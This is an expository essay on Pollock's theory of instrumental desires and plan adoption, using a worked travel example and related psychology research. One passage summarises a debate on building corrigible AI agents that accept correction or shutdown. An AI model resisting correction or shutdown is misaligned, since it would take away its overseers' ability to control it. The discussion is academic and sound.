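
On Pollock's account, Ruth's decision to fly itself produces a desire for a ticket, without her having to evaluate the ticket again. Hitchcock lists three transitions in Pollock's model that go beyond forming beliefs and that can be rational or irrational: from beliefs about possible goals to desires for them, from beliefs about the relative values of plans to an intention, and from the agent's strongest present desire to an action. The list leaves out the move from an intention to an instrumental desire,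 with good reason. Ruth already counted the cost of the ticket when she compared flying with driving. If she weighed the ticket again by itself, she would find only a loss of 20, so it is better for the desire to follow automatically from the plan. Anyone who thinks she is wrong to want a ticket therefore has to find fault with her plan to fly.

### Which steps the agent comes to want

Ruth's plan requires a ticket, a journey to O'Hare and a taxi at the other end. She may start wanting all of these as soon as she adopts the plan, or she may at first want only the ticket, which needs her attention now.

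Hitchcock says in summary that instrumental desires come from *partial* plans and start further planning, which gives some support to the narrower reading. Ruth still has to choose a flight and a way of paying, so a desire for the ticket can start that planning. If she already knows exactly how she will get to O'Hare, because she takes the same train every month, a desire to be there would have no planning to start. When the day comes, she will need a present-tense action desire to make her leave. But Hitchcock doesn't say there that a settled step produces *no* desire, and if someone asked Ruth whether she wanted to be at O'Hare on the morning of her flight, she would surely say yes.

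Pollock's descriptions don't settle whether OSCAR takes up a plan's steps all at once or in turn. *The Theoretical Basis* says only that when OSCAR finds a plan it should adopt, it starts asking whether the conditions for the plan's steps are satisfied. The chapter also describes these as questions, where the 1995 account describes instrumental desires. *Planning Agents* leaves the details of carrying out a plan to the 1995 book.

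Two examples in Pollock's *Planning Agents* show that an agent need not want everything its plan will turn out to involve. In one, he decides to go into the kitchen and make an espresso, but doesn't decide whether to grind the beans or fill the boiler first until he is near the machine. His plan doesn't specify the order when he sets out, so adopting it can't have made him want to grind the beans first. In the other, he is visiting someone's house, sees a dish of delicious-looking candy, and plans to take a piece if his host offers him one. The plan can't succeed without the offer, but he may do nothing to bring it about, or he may gaze at the dish and remark that it looks good. Pollock says this depends on, among other things, whether he can think of a way to get the offer. An adopted plan can therefore include conditions that the agent only waits for. He might *hope* for the offer, but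 if he does nothing about it, his hope doesn't function as an instrumental desire.

The most efficient design would have the agent store everything the plan requires, as OSCAR's links do, and form an active desire only when there is something to settle or do. Ruth would then want the ticket at once and start thinking about the taxi when she lands. This fits the purpose Pollock gives to instrumental desires, and an agent with limited attention would not have to attend to every step at once. The choice between the two readings also becomes partly a matter of how "desire" is defined. Ruth wants the taxi from the moment she adopts the plan if a stored requirement that can become active later counts as a desire, but at first she wants only the ticket if a desire has to be prompting some planning now.

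## How instrumental desires depend on their plans and lapse with them

Suppose Ruth has decided to fly but hasn't bought her ticket, and her friend phones to say she will be abroad that weekend. For months afterwards, Ruth may still want to see her friend, but she should stop wanting the ticket at once, because she no longer has a plan that requires it.

The table compares the two kinds of desire in an agent that reasons as Pollock thinks it should.

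| | Primitive desire | Instrumental desire |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | An optative disposition, or a judgement that the goal is worth having | The adoption of a plan |
| Support | The same disposition or judgement | A plan that the agent still holds and that still requires the thing |
| Strength | What reaching the goal would add | What the rest of the plan would add |
| Criticism | The goal is worth less than the agent supposes | The plan is a poor one, or does not require the thing |
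| Proper end | The agent reaches the goal, or finds that it isn't worth having | The agent gets the thing, or no longer holds a plan that requires it |

The entry on the strength of instrumental desires extends Pollock's rule, which Hitchcock reports only for desires to act now. In the earlier figures, flying was worth 30 to Ruth and driving 15, so the rule gives her desire for a plane ticket a strength of 30. But if the flights sold out, she would drive and be only 15 worse off, so she should pay at most 15 above the normal fare.

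Ruth also can't add up the values of the steps. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, a page in an online encyclopedia, warns that adding up instrumental values may count the same value twice. If Ruth gave the ticket, the ride to O'Hare and the taxi each the full value of the visit, she would count the visit three times.

A primitive desire can be for something with only instrumental value. In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock says that most of our desires are for such things. His disappointed traveller wanted to go abroad for the sights, the people and the food, but she could want this without having adopted any plan that required going abroad. Her desire was therefore primitive by the 1995 definition, although the value of travel was instrumental. The 2001 paper has a looser definition, which counts a desire as instrumental if it comes from reasoning about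 means and ends. Only desires that are instrumental by the 1995 definition depend on an adopted plan and lapse with it.

### Why an adopted plan stays open to withdrawal

Pollock gives two reasons in *The Theoretical Basis* why an agent must be ready to give up a plan it has adopted. Its beliefs about the world may change, and so may its estimate of the plan's value as a result. It may also find a better plan, even if all its beliefs were true, because it adopted the first plan before comparing every alternative.

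Because OSCAR treats adopting a plan as a kind of judgement, it can withdraw plans in the same way as it withdraws beliefs. Each judgement rests on an argument, which new information can defeat. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support it. Suppose Ruth believes that her friend will be at home because the friend sent her a message saying so. A neighbour's report that the friend will be away rebuts Ruth's belief. Noticing that the message is a year old only undercuts it, leaving Ruth with no reason to believe either that her friend will be at home or that she won't.

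A defeated argument can become good again. If Ruth learns that the neighbour was talking about someone else, her original reason for flying holds again, as does her reason for wanting a ticket, so she doesn't have to work out the plan a second time.

Ties are an exception, as with Buridan's ass. Pollock speaks of changing plans only when the new plan is *better*, so Ruth can keep her plan to fly even if she thinks of an equally good plan to take the train. If equally good plans defeated each other, as equally well supported beliefs do when they conflict, she would be left with no plan.

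These points imply a rule for each thing that a plan requires:

an instrumental desire for X should last only while the agent holds at least one plan that requires X and does not yet have X

### When the friend cancels

If Ruth's friend will certainly be away, flying to Los Angeles would cost Ruth 50 and get her nothing she wanted. She should drop the plan, and with it her desires for the ticket, the ride to O'Hare and the taxi. Her desire to see her friend doesn't depend on them, so it remains just as strong and can start a search for another weekend. If Ruth had instead quarrelled with her friend and no longer wanted to see her, she would have no reason to keep the plan or to want anything it required.

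People usually drop an instrumental desire without effort once they know its plan won't work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, observes in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that people don't usually drive to the supermarket for chocolate if they know the chocolate is gone. He finds that they get confused about means and ends mainly when they discuss the distinction in the abstract.

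The case is harder if the friend says only that she *may* have to work. Let p be the probability that the visit succeeds. Compared with staying at home, flying is then worth

before Ruth buys the ticket: 100p − 50

after she buys it, with no refund: 100p − 30

Before buying, she should keep the plan only if p is above 0.5. Afterwards, she should keep it if p is above 0.3, because she can't get back the 20 she paid. If p is 0.4, she should go if she already has a ticket but shouldn't buy one.

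### When a cheaper train turns up

Now suppose that the friend is free, but Ruth discovers a train that she hadn't known about. The fare is 10, the journey costs her another 35 in time and discomfort, and the probability of success is 0.9:

train: 0.9 × 100 − 45 = 45

Flying is worth 30, so she should switch to the train. She should stop wanting a plane ticket and start wanting a train ticket, even though her beliefs about the flight were all correct. Some of her other desires should survive the change. If she needs someone to feed her cat, she needs that however she travels. But she now needs a ride to the station instead of to O'Hare.

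If she has already bought a plane ticket that the airline won't refund, the rest of the flying plan is worth 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50, which is more than the train's 45, so she should fly. If the airline would refund the full 20, taking the train would be worth 45 + 20 = 65, and she should switch. Her new plan would include returning the ticket, so she might now want the airline's phone number.

### When two plans require the same ticket

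Suppose next that Ruth also has a job interview in Los Angeles that weekend, and her friend cancels before she has bought a ticket. She still has a reason to want the ticket. In OSCAR, a conclusion is justified as long as at least one undefeated argument supports it. Similarly, a desire that two plans support should remain justified if only one of them lapses.

This holds only if the second plan is still worth carrying out by itself. Let the interview have an expected benefit of 60 and let the two plans share the cost of 50:

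both plans: 80 + 60 − 50 = 90

interview alone: 60 − 50 = 10

Ruth should still go, so she should still want the ticket. But if the interview had an expected benefit of only 45, both plans together would be worth 75 and the interview alone −5. The interview would then be worth attending only if she were going anyway, so when her friend cancels, she should drop it too. Her desire for the ticket should lapse even though she held a second plan that required it. Pollock's agent would drop the desire because it weighs changes to its whole set of plans, whereas an agent that only removed the first plan and looked for another that mentioned the ticket would wrongly keep it.

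The second plan also affects how much Ruth should want the ticket. Pollock denies that two arguments for a belief can justify it more strongly than either does separately, a view he reaffirmed in a 2002 article on degrees of justification. Desires can't follow that rule, because without a ticket Ruth would lose both the visit and the interview, so she has more reason to want one than she would for either alone. If OSCAR is to handle desires as it handles beliefs, it needs a separate way to track their strength.

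### Whether the steps of a plan protect one another

An instrumental desire also gets its limits from its plan. Ruth wants a ticket, but not one so expensive that she can't afford a taxi at the other end. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues from cases like this that instrumental goals differ in kind from terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake.

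They imagine someone whose only goal, ever, is to bake a chocolate cake. He doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. He has no cocoa powder, so he has to go out for some. If the oven melts before he bakes the cake, or he breaks the eggs in his rush to the supermarket, he can't bake it. His goal of getting cocoa therefore carries an implicit constraint not to make the other steps much harder. In their second example, he is one of several chefs in a restaurant, and a customer has ordered the cake. He doesn't know what the next customers will want or what the other chefs are doing, so he has reason to save ingredients, free up counter space and put the eggs back where others can find them.

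Wentworth and Lorell are interested in *corrigibility*, roughly an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They suggest building an agent that has no terminal goals and only respects the constraints most plans share. Max Harms agrees that a part of an agent should let the whole redirect it or stop it. But he objects that the chefs cooperate because they share an end, and he sees no reason why an agent without terminal goals would respect agents whose ends differ from its own. A reply in the post's defence is that the constraints would forbid interfering with goals of many different kinds. Harms finds this neat but doubts it would work as stated, because constraints are usually either too easy to get around or so strict that they paralyse the agent. He expects planners in simple situations to check each action against the final goal instead, which an agent without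 a final goal can't do.

Another commenter points out that pursuing one instrumental goal can interfere with others. For example, a head chef may close the restaurant for renovation, which helps the business but keeps the other chefs from cooking.

The most damaging reply is that the cake example compares having a single goal with having several. The baker is careful on the way to the supermarket because he has other subgoals that matter about as much as the cocoa. If he had a second *terminal* goal, such as keeping a nice kitchen, he would also be careful with the oven. Having several goals therefore explains most of the contrast, whether or not they are instrumental.

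The steps of a plan still differ from separate ends in that they are often worthless without one another, while separate ends usually keep their value. If Ruth spends all her money on a first-class seat and can't afford the taxi from the airport to her friend, the seat is wasted. But if she loses her job by taking the weekend off, she has still seen her friend. Pollock's theory can explain this difference without a special kind of goal, because Ruth judges the ticket as part of a plan that includes the taxi.

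### Desires that outlive their plans

A desire that continues after its plan has ended no longer has these limits. Ruth knows she has enough money when she has the 20 she needs for her ticket, but someone who wants money for no further purpose has no amount that would be enough.

John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that money was originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles and that people wanted it for what it could buy. Through association they come to want it for itself, and their desire to have it may become stronger than their desire to spend it. Mill was defending the view that people desire only happiness, so he argued that for such a person money has become *part* of happiness.

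In 1937, the American psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for his view that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and can then continue without them. In one of his examples, a man first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a rich banker who has no need to sail, but he still longs for the sea.

Before deciding that such a desire has become primitive, one has to rule out two simpler explanations. The agent may not have noticed that the plan is gone. If Ruth forgets for a moment that her friend has cancelled and opens the airline's website, her desire for a ticket should disappear as soon as she remembers. Or another plan may support the desire. A retired woman who no longer needs to save for a house may want money in case she falls ill. Money is useful for so many things, including plans that people haven't made yet, that a desire for it outlasting any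 one plan is very little evidence that the desire is primitive. A better test case would be a man who knows he has a month to live, has nobody to leave his money to, and still can't bear to spend it.

If his desire still sets him looking for ways to get more money, it is primitive in Pollock's sense, whatever its history, because it sets a goal that he doesn't derive from any plan he has adopted. It would be more accurate, though, to say that a new desire has replaced the old one than that an instrumental desire has become primitive. While he was saving for particular things, money came before so many satisfactions that he acquired a conditioned disposition to pursue it, which remained after the instrumental desires lapsed with their plans. Mill's appeal to association fits this explanation. Designers can produce a similar result in artificial agents, because reward functions often mix what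 people want for itself with what they want as a means, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*.

A desire of this kind isn't irrational just because it has lost its original purpose. If Allport's banker enjoys sailing more than anything else he could do with his weekends, Pollock wouldn't call his desire to sail irrational. The dying miser should ask whether keeping his money makes him like his situation more than spending it would. He may never have asked this, like the traveller in Pollock's *Evaluative Cognition* who goes abroad for years without enjoying it and still sincerely says she likes foreign travel.

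### Likings that are hard to override

The miser may also know that his money does him no good and still want it. In *Irrationality and Cognition*, a paper he presented in 2004, Pollock argued that practical irrationality comes from people's general difficulty in overriding conditioned feature-likings, such as the miser's liking for having money. This would explain why people find it easy to stop wanting a ticket and hard to stop wanting money. Ruth can withdraw the plan behind her desire for the ticket by reasoning, but reasoning can't undo the repeated experience that produced the miser's liking.

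In Pollock's slides for *Rational Agents*, reasoning monitors the Q&I modules as well as overriding them. The miser can see that his liking is mistaken, so his monitoring works, but his attempt to override the liking fails. Pollock adds in the 2004 paper that people who notice they are being irrational tend to want to correct it. So the miser may also want to be rid of his desire for money, and could plan around it, for example by asking a friend to give the money away.

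The abstract of the published version, *Irrationality and cognition* (2008), attributes irrationality to difficulty in overriding "built-in shortcut modules" and no longer mentions conditioned likings. This covers more cases, since a built-in fear can be as hard to override as a learned liking. Both versions make the strong claim that all irrationality, in belief as well as in action, has a single source. Suppose Ruth has a ticket that she can't return and knows that her friend will be away. The rest of the plan is now worth −30, but she flies anyway because she has paid. Her desire to get to O'Hare is reasonable given her plan, but she should have dropped the plan. Pollock could plausibly say that she can't override a conditioned dislike of waste. That explanation is less plausible for someone who feels no such dislike and never reconsiders a plan after hearing news that should have changed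 it.

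## How an instrumental desire starts further planning

An instrumental desire can start further planning only if the agent has adopted a plan with gaps, as Ruth did when she decided to fly before choosing a flight.

### Why sensible plans have gaps

Pollock argues in *Planning Agents* that it is often rational to adopt a plan before working out every detail. An agent never knows everything that bears on a plan, even one as simple as walking across a room, where the cat may run underfoot. If it waited until it could fill in every detail, it would never act. So people plan in large steps that they expect, from general experience, to be able to carry out somehow. Researchers call this hierarchical planning. Pollock's examples of large steps range from making a cup of coffee to getting a PhD in computer science, which a student can reasonably plan to do without knowing what the thesis will be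 about. Hitchcock reports that Bratman, from whom Pollock took the idea of intentions, also holds that plans are typically partial.

Pollock may plan to do something this afternoon, but he rarely plans to do it at 3:07:13 PM, and he denies that this is sloppy. A small change in timing hardly ever affects a plan's value, so choosing an exact time would waste the agent's effort.

Leaving details open also makes room for other plans. An agent in a complicated world keeps learning of new opportunities and adopting new goals, and it should plan for these with as little disruption to its existing plans as possible. Pollock considers this flexibility the main virtue of "least commitment planning", in which the agent fixes the order, timing and method of its steps only when it needs to. If Ruth plans to buy her ticket some time this week, she can accept a colleague's invitation to lunch on Tuesday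 without rearranging anything. If she had scheduled the purchase for one o'clock that day, she would have a needless conflict to resolve.

Leaving a detail open can be worthwhile even if no other plan comes along. Suppose the only risk to Ruth's trip is a one-in-five chance that work will call her friend away, and Ruth will know in a week. The visit is worth 100 to her, the time and discomfort of the journey are a loss of 30, and a nonrefundable ticket costs 20 today.

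buy now: 0.8 × (100 − 30) − 20 = 36

wait a week: 0.8 × (100 − 30 − next week's fare)

If the fare stays at 20, waiting is worth 40, because she won't have paid for a ticket she can't use. She should buy now only if she expects next week's fare to be above 25. (Flying came out at 30 in the earlier comparison because Ruth bore the cost of the journey even when the visit failed. Here she stays at home if her friend is away.)

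Leaving gaps in a plan can also cause problems. The logician Richmond Thomason (2011), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, describes a man who decides to visit his stockbroker in person for the first time. He takes a bus downtown, finds the building and discovers that the office is on the 22nd floor. He strongly dislikes elevators and isn't feeling energetic, so he reconsiders. He could have phoned ahead to ask about the floor. Most visitors would have no reason to ask, but someone who hates elevators might have thought of it. An agent should leave open only what it can expect to settle later without too much difficulty, and that depends on what it knows about itself as well as about the world.

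### From a flight to a click

Pollock's own flight to Los Angeles is one of these large steps, which is why he can plan the rest of the trip before he looks up the schedules. He describes this in terms of steps and missing knowledge. If we add the instrumental desires of the 1995 account, Ruth's planning might go like this:

1. She has adopted the plan to fly, so she wants a ticket.
2. She can get a ticket by choosing a flight and paying for it, but she can't choose without knowing Friday's departure times, so she wants to know them.
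3. She can find them on the airline's website. She knows how to open it, so she has nothing more to plan and opens it.
4. She sees that only the four o'clock flight will get her there in time for dinner. To catch it she must leave work early, so she now wants her manager's permission.
5. Her manager agrees. She chooses the flight, enters her card number and presses "buy".

Ruth's desire for a ticket works much as her desire to see her friend did earlier. It sets a goal, and she reasons backwards from it until she reaches something she can simply do. This process can also add requirements, as her desire for permission shows. Her plan to fly did not require her to leave work early until she chose the four o'clock flight.

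This search is much narrower than the first one because the plan has already ruled out most options. When Ruth was first planning how to see her friend, she could have considered any way for them to meet. Now she considers only tickets to Los Angeles for that Friday, and only at fares that make flying better than driving, which on the earlier figures means fares below 35.

Suppose every flight arriving in time costs 40. Ruth should then stop looking for a ticket and reconsider whether to fly or drive, and driving is now the better choice. The planning that her desire started has given her a reason to drop the desire. Pollock allows for this, since he expects that carrying out a plan will involve its "refinement, revision, or abortion". An agent filling in a plan has to keep checking whether the plan is still worth having.

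### Desires to find something out

Ruth's wish to know the departure times is an epistemic desire, a desire to know something, like her earlier wish to know roughly what a ticket would cost. Adopting the plan gives her more of these desires, and each one leads her to decide again what to do. *The Theoretical Basis* lists actions that might answer a question, such as looking at a clock, asking someone, or spending years on research with a linear accelerator. The longer ones need plans of their own, which raise further questions. If Ruth's internet connection is down, she has to plan another way to find out the departure times, and that plan may make her want to know whether her neighbour is at home.

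Pollock says that most, and perhaps all, of the complexities of our reasoning about facts come from questions that arose in planning, so that "theoretical physics may ultimately emerge from trying to catch lunch." This is probably too strong, since a child who asks why the sky is blue doesn't usually have a plan that depends on the answer. But the theory doesn't depend on this claim. An agent can't tell in advance which facts it will need, so a designer would have good reason to build in some curiosity, which would be an optative disposition like hunger.

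How sure does Ruth have to be of the departure times? OSCAR gives each question a degree of interest, which is higher the more serious the matter is, and each conclusion a degree of justification. A conclusion settles a question only if

degree of justification ≥ degree of interest

For a weekend visit, the timetable on the website is good enough, but if Ruth were flying out to donate a kidney, she should also phone the airline. The rule doesn't include the time, money or effort needed to find out, but the agent can weigh these when planning how to get the answer. If every way of finding out takes more than the answer is worth, the agent has no plan worth adopting and should act without knowing.

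### Details settled on the way

The agent fills some gaps in a plan only while carrying it out. Pollock's plan to make an espresso has three steps: walk to the kitchen door, walk from there to the machine, and prepare the coffee. He sets off without deciding where to put his feet, and places them in response to obstacles and his sense of balance. What he does first at the machine may depend on where he happens to be standing, which task occurs to him first, "or mere whim". Instead of making a schedule, he may decide to do one thing now, do it, and then decide to do another.

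Pollock's skill at walking takes care of where his feet go, so it would be odd to say that he desires to put his left foot on a particular tile and plans how to get it there. Choosing whether to start with the beans or the boiler is a decision, but it takes no planning. But if he finds no beans in the cupboard, he has a problem to solve, and wanting beans could start him thinking about which shops are open.

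Thomason gives the example of someone typing an email, who starts with a rough idea of what to say and works out the wording while typing, perhaps at 70 words a minute. That is more than one word a second, which leaves no time to form a desire for each word and plan how to produce it. Instrumental desires can therefore explain only some of the ways people fill in their plans. They are most useful for gaps the agent must remember and come back to, such as a ticket to buy next week.

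### When the planning begins

Ruth may want a ticket as soon as she decides to fly but not think about flights until Thursday. The program OSCAR keeps pieces of reasoning in a queue and takes them in an order that depends partly on how important the question is. Pollock says that such an agent can interrupt its planning when a more important goal arises and resume later without losing its work. Any agent in a changing world needs this ability. Thomason gives the example of a woman who is working in her garden when she sees smoke coming from a window of her house.

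The queue also avoids a regress. If Ruth had to plan when to plan, she would have to plan when to do that planning too, and so on, so something other than planning has to determine what she thinks about next.

To decide which question to deal with first, an agent needs a measure of urgency as well as importance. Ruth's tax return matters more than her weekend, but it isn't due for months, and the flight may sell out tomorrow. If she went by importance alone, she would do her taxes first and might find the flight sold out. The strength of a desire, as the earlier sections defined it, can't measure urgency, because the rest of Ruth's plan may be worth the same to her on Monday as on Thursday, while the risk of leaving the ticket for another day goes up.

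An example from Wassel and Thomason suggests how to add urgency. They propose that a robot should want to recharge whenever its battery isn't full, with a priority that rises as the charge falls. If it were programmed to recharge only when the battery fell below 50 per cent, it would have no reason to recharge at 90 per cent, even if it were standing beside a charger with nothing else to do. Ruth's desire for a ticket could work the same way. Three weeks ahead, she would look at flights only if she happened to be online with time to spare, but as the seats ran out she would put other things aside.

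### Planning that starts automatically

In Wassel and Thomason's own account, planning starts before the agent commits to anything. A desire together with a perceived opportunity produces a provisional goal, and choosing this goal automatically triggers planning. The agent presumes planning will end in an intention, but may reject the resulting plan because it requires too much or conflicts with something else. In one of their examples, a conference invites a computer scientist to give a talk. She makes attending a provisional goal and starts planning, although the dates clash with a family reunion and she is about to move house.

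Another example is closer to Ruth's ticket. A traveller unpacks in a hotel and finds he has forgotten his toothpaste. He doesn't know where to buy any and has no time to find out. Later, on his way to an appointment, he passes a drugstore, decides on the spot to buy toothpaste and goes in.

Wassel and Thomason explain this by starting from his habitual desire to brush his teeth at bedtime. They propose a rule that passes desires on from actions to the things the actions require:

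if the agent wants to do A in certain circumstances, and A requires resource R, then the agent wants to have R in those circumstances, with the same priority

By this rule the traveller has always wanted toothpaste at bedtime, but the desire is usually dormant. When he notices that the tube is missing, getting toothpaste becomes a provisional goal and he starts to plan. The plan stalls because he doesn't know where a drugstore is. The planner records this as an obstacle, and he forms a desire to know where one is. Seeing the drugstore satisfies that desire and reactivates the stalled plan, which he can now complete, adopt and carry out. The new desire depends on the original one. If he no longer needed to brush his teeth, he would no longer need to know where the drugstore was.

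Wassel and Thomason argue that an ordinary planning agent couldn't do this by setting subgoals, because it must complete a plan before it can intend to carry it out, and the traveller has no complete plan. Pollock's agent can adopt the partial plan "buy toothpaste somewhere before bedtime" and want toothpaste because of that plan, leaving open where to buy it. So for Pollock, the traveller may have intended to buy toothpaste since he unpacked, while for Wassel and Thomason he forms the intention outside the drugstore. Ordinary speech seems to allow both descriptions. Pollock's would be more natural if the traveller had told his wife on the telephone that he was going to buy toothpaste, and theirs if he had shrugged and forgotten about it.

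Ruth goes looking for the departure times, but the traveller in the toothpaste case isn't looking for a drugstore when he sees one. An instrumental desire can therefore help an agent even when the agent isn't planning, provided it notices that something it sees would fill a gap in its plan. OSCAR could presumably do this, since it stores its unanswered questions and also reasons forwards from what it perceives.

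Automatic planning also makes more sense for instrumental desires than for passing ones. A person has far more passing desires than time to plan for them, and Wassel and Thomason limit how many become goals by requiring an opportunity first. An instrumental desire has passed a stricter test, because the agent has already compared plans and adopted one that requires what is desired. Ruth may waste an evening if she plans for every trip that appeals to her, but she is much less likely to waste it by planning how to get a ticket for a trip she has decided to take.

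### Where the planning stops

Ruth could keep dividing her plan into smaller steps indefinitely. Buying the ticket involves entering a card number, which involves pressing keys, which involves moving her fingers. In Aristotle's account, deliberation stops at an action within the person's power, and Ruth's planning can stop there too. What counts as one action depends on her experience. She takes the train to O'Hare every month, so taking it is a single step for her. A visitor to Chicago would have to find out which line to take and where to buy a ticket.

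Pollock thinks it very important that agents do no more planning than they have to, because planning is slow and uses resources they need for other things. He says people remember plans that have worked before and reuse them. The more plans an agent has stored, the sooner its planning can stop.

Preparing for more than one answer also lets an agent stop. Pollock may plan to take one route across town unless the traffic is heavy, and another if it is. He doesn't need to check the traffic before he leaves, since he'll see it on the way.

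These shortcuts don't guarantee that the agent will ever finish thinking. According to *The Theoretical Basis*, a reasoner like OSCAR may go on forever in complicated cases, because there may always be another argument that would change its conclusions. When the agent has to act, it acts on its current beliefs, which Pollock regards as "innocent until proven guilty". In *Planning Agents* he adds that the agent should keep looking for conflicts between its plans, but at a low priority, so that the search doesn't crowd out everything else.

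This works well for Ruth because her flight leaves on Friday, but it works less well for plans without a deadline. Someone who means to write to an old friend one day could take years to decide how to begin. They need another reason to stop planning, which can be that more planning isn't worth the time it would take. For example, if Ruth has compared ten flights and another hour of searching would probably save her less than the hour is worth to her, she should book the best one she has found.

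### Experiments on unfinished goals

If Pollock's account describes human beings, a goal should occupy people more when they still have planning to do for it. Masicampo and Baumeister (2011), in *Consider it done!*, tested something close to this in several experiments with students. They reminded participants of an unfulfilled goal and then gave them an unrelated task. The goal caused intrusive thoughts during reading in two studies, made words connected with it come to mind more easily in two others, and made participants worse at solving anagrams in another.

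These effects disappeared for participants who first had the chance to make a specific plan for the goal, although they hadn't yet done anything to achieve it. How seriously they planned mattered. In the anagram study, the people who later carried out their plans were the ones who had stopped having intrusions. Participants' feelings about the goal didn't seem to need to change for the effects to disappear. Masicampo and Baumeister conclude that making a plan suspends the drive towards a goal until the time the plan specifies.

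This fits Pollock's account quite well. People with a goal but no plan still have planning to do, while people with a specific plan have little or none. But the account of instrumental desires is about people who have adopted a plan and left part of it open, and the experiments compared specific plans with no plan. To test the account, one could ask a third group to decide only *how* they will travel and leave the booking for later. If the account is right, they should be distracted less by thoughts of the friend they are going to see and more by thoughts of tickets. Even that result wouldn't show that a desire was responsible, since an intention with a gap in it might draw attention to the gap just as well.

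Masicampo and Baumeister related their work to the Zeigarnik effect, the supposed tendency to remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones. The psychologist Kurt Lewin had proposed that forming an intention creates a tension that lasts until the person fulfils the intention. In 1927 Bluma Zeigarnik gave people about twenty tasks, interrupted some, and reported that they later recalled more of the interrupted ones. A year later Maria Ovsiankina reported that people tend to go back to interrupted tasks without being asked.

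Only Ovsiankina's finding has held up. Ghibellini and Meier, in *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025), combined the results of 59 publications. On the most common measure, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every finished one, so interruption gave no advantage. Zeigarnik's figure was 1.9, partly because she averaged each person's ratio. If one person recalls four interrupted tasks and one finished task, and another recalls one interrupted task and four finished ones, their ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average above 2 even though together they recalled five of each. Recalculated from average recall, Zeigarnik's result is still 1.61, but most later studies have not found a similar advantage.

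The evidence against the Zeigarnik effect does little to weaken Pollock's account or the 2011 experiments, which measured intrusive thoughts, not how many tasks people could list afterwards. Ruth needs to go back to her unfinished plan at the right time, and she can do that without remembering it better than her finished plans.

Resumption is therefore the more relevant finding. Across 21 publications, people resumed interrupted tasks 67 per cent of the time, with rates in individual publications ranging from 36 to 100 per cent. In an online experiment by Birk and colleagues, 875 people were playing a computer game when a message about a network problem told them to wait for 60 seconds. About 74 per cent dismissed the message and went on playing. Ghibellini and Meier point out that 67 per cent is well above a chance rate of 50 per cent, but it isn't clear why people with no wish to finish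 should resume half the time. It would be better to compare interrupted people with people who had already finished the same task. In an experiment by Reeve and colleagues, participants remained interested in puzzles after completing them, so some of the resumption may be due to enjoyment.

One of the studies in the meta-analysis suggests that the experiments may be measuring primitive desires. McGraw and Fiala interrupted students who were doing a jigsaw puzzle, having told some of them that they would be paid for taking part. The students who expected payment were less likely to go back to the puzzle. McGraw and Fiala proposed that these students' goal had become taking part, so they didn't need to finish. Pollock could similarly say that, for a student who is there for the money, the puzzle is a step in a plan to get paid, and the plan no longer requires the puzzle once the experimenter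 interrupts. A student who goes back to the puzzle without expecting payment probably just wants to finish it.

A better test of instrumental desires would interrupt people in the middle of a task they need to finish for a further purpose. For example, an experimenter could promise people a prize for completing five puzzles, interrupt everyone during the third, and tell half of them that the prize is no longer available. If people want to finish because of the prize, those who can still win it should go back to the third puzzle much more often than those who can't.

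## How a desire to act now starts an action

Ruth has planned far enough that she can now simply choose a flight and press "buy". She plans to do it some time this week. The plan doesn't require her to do it at any particular moment before Friday, so she could keep to it all week and still end up without a ticket.

Choosing an exact time wouldn't quite solve the problem. If Ruth plans to buy her ticket at noon on Wednesday, she won't buy it until she realises that it is *now* noon on Wednesday. In *So you think you exist?* (2004), Pollock and the philosopher Jenann Ismael argue that a sophisticated general-purpose agent has to think in terms of "I", "here" and "now", which pick things out without describing them. "Noon on Wednesday" is a description, so Ruth has to connect it with the present before she can act.

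Believing that she ought to buy the ticket now isn't enough to start the action either. Hitchcock points out that people can say without contradiction that they ought to invite their friends to dinner, "but let's not."

According to Pollock's *Planning Agents*, researchers once thought of carrying out a plan as something like running a computer program. In a simple program, each instruction starts when the one before it ends. But Ruth's next step may come days after her last, with work, meals and other people's plans in between. To start the step, Pollock therefore adds a present-tense action desire, which is a desire to perform a particular action now.

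### Acting on the strongest desire

In the 1995 model, as Hitchcock describes it, a present-tense action desire can come from an adopted plan or directly from an optative disposition. For example, Ruth wants to press "buy" because of her plan, but she may want to eat the soup in front of her only because she is hungry. When such desires conflict, the agent acts on the strongest.

This is a sensible way to choose only if the strengths are right. Pollock's rule for desires that come from plans is

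strength of the desire to take the next step = expected likability of the plan's tail

where the tail is the part of the plan that remains to be carried out. The step alone would be a poor guide, since the ticket by itself is only a cost.

Everyday talk about wanting is less clear on this point. Blumberg and Hawthorne, in *Desire*, ask whether a person wants the first event in a series to be the one with the highest expected return or the one that begins the best series. They argue that existing theories of what "wants" means can't answer this, and that the answer depends partly on which alternatives the context supplies. Pollock's rule favours the event that begins the best series, and an agent needs to favour that event in order to pay for anything in advance.

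A desire can start only an attempt at an action, and the attempt may fail. Pollock argued in a 2003 article that standard decision theory goes wrong by ignoring that an agent may be unable to perform an action, or even to try. If the airline's website rejects one payment in ten, and Ruth loses nothing but the trip when it does, then trying to carry out a plan worth 30 to her has an expected value of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

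### What the rest of the plan is worth

Suppose that payments always go through, and that a colleague offers Ruth a place on a sailing trip the same weekend. He needs an answer now, and her desire to say yes has a strength of 40. With the earlier figures for flying, the tail of her own plan is worth

before she buys the ticket: 0.8 × 100 − 50 = 30

after she buys it: 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50

If her friend asks her to go sailing before she has bought a ticket, she should go. If he asks an hour later, when she has a ticket she can't return, she should turn him down, even though she likes him and sailing just as much as before.

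The 20 she has spent drops out because she has lost it whatever she does next. She could include it, as long as she subtracts it from both options:

fly: 50 − 20 = 30

sail: 40 − 20 = 20

Flying is still better by 10. She would be wrong to subtract the ticket price only from the value of flying, because flying would then seem worth 30 and sailing 40. She would go sailing and end up with 20 instead of 30.

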